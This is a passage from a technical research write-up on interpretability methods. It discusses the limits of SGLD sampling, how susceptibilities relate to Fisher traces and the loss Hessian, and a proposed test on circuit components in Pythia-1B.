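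The sampler may also be insensitive to fine detail in the data. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) compares two SGLD chains that receive the same noise, one using the true data distribution and the other a simplified version. If the loss gradients for the two distributions are nearly equal, the chains stay close with high probability. An estimate from such a chain can reveal little about a mechanism that handles only the patterns missing from the simplified data.

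### Susceptibilities remain untested

Ji and colleagues did not measure susceptibilities and mention them only as related work. All their LLC-type quantities are based on a component's average loss or its derivatives, not on a covariance with the loss on particular data.

The concern about sampling still applies, since Baker and colleagues also drew their weights with SGLD. The finding that Fisher traces mostly follow a shared trend does not carry over so easily. Write H for the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to a component's weights, and H_z for the same matrix for example z. If the draws are close to Gaussian noise with standard deviation r, and we ignore the difference between the two kinds of chain, the covariance formula gives

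χ_z ≈ −(r⁴/2) · tr[ H(H_z − H) ].

The loss on a single example usually has both a slope and curvature at the trained weights, but the slope has no net effect because positive and negative disturbances cancel. The remaining effect depends on whether the example is sensitive to the same directions as the average loss. A Fisher trace sums the curvatures and discards their directions, so two components can have equal traces but opposite susceptibilities, as the weights a and b did in the two-weight example.

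So susceptibilities could contain information about a circuit that is missing from traces and counts, even if susceptibilities also come only from curvature. *Towards Spectroscopy* makes the nearest existing comparison, between posterior draws and Gaussian noise, but Pythia-14M had no independently identified circuit to compare them with. In Pythia-1B, a researcher could measure how the 26 circuit components respond to individual bracket positions and test whether those responses separate the five stages better than the formula above or a set of single ablations does.
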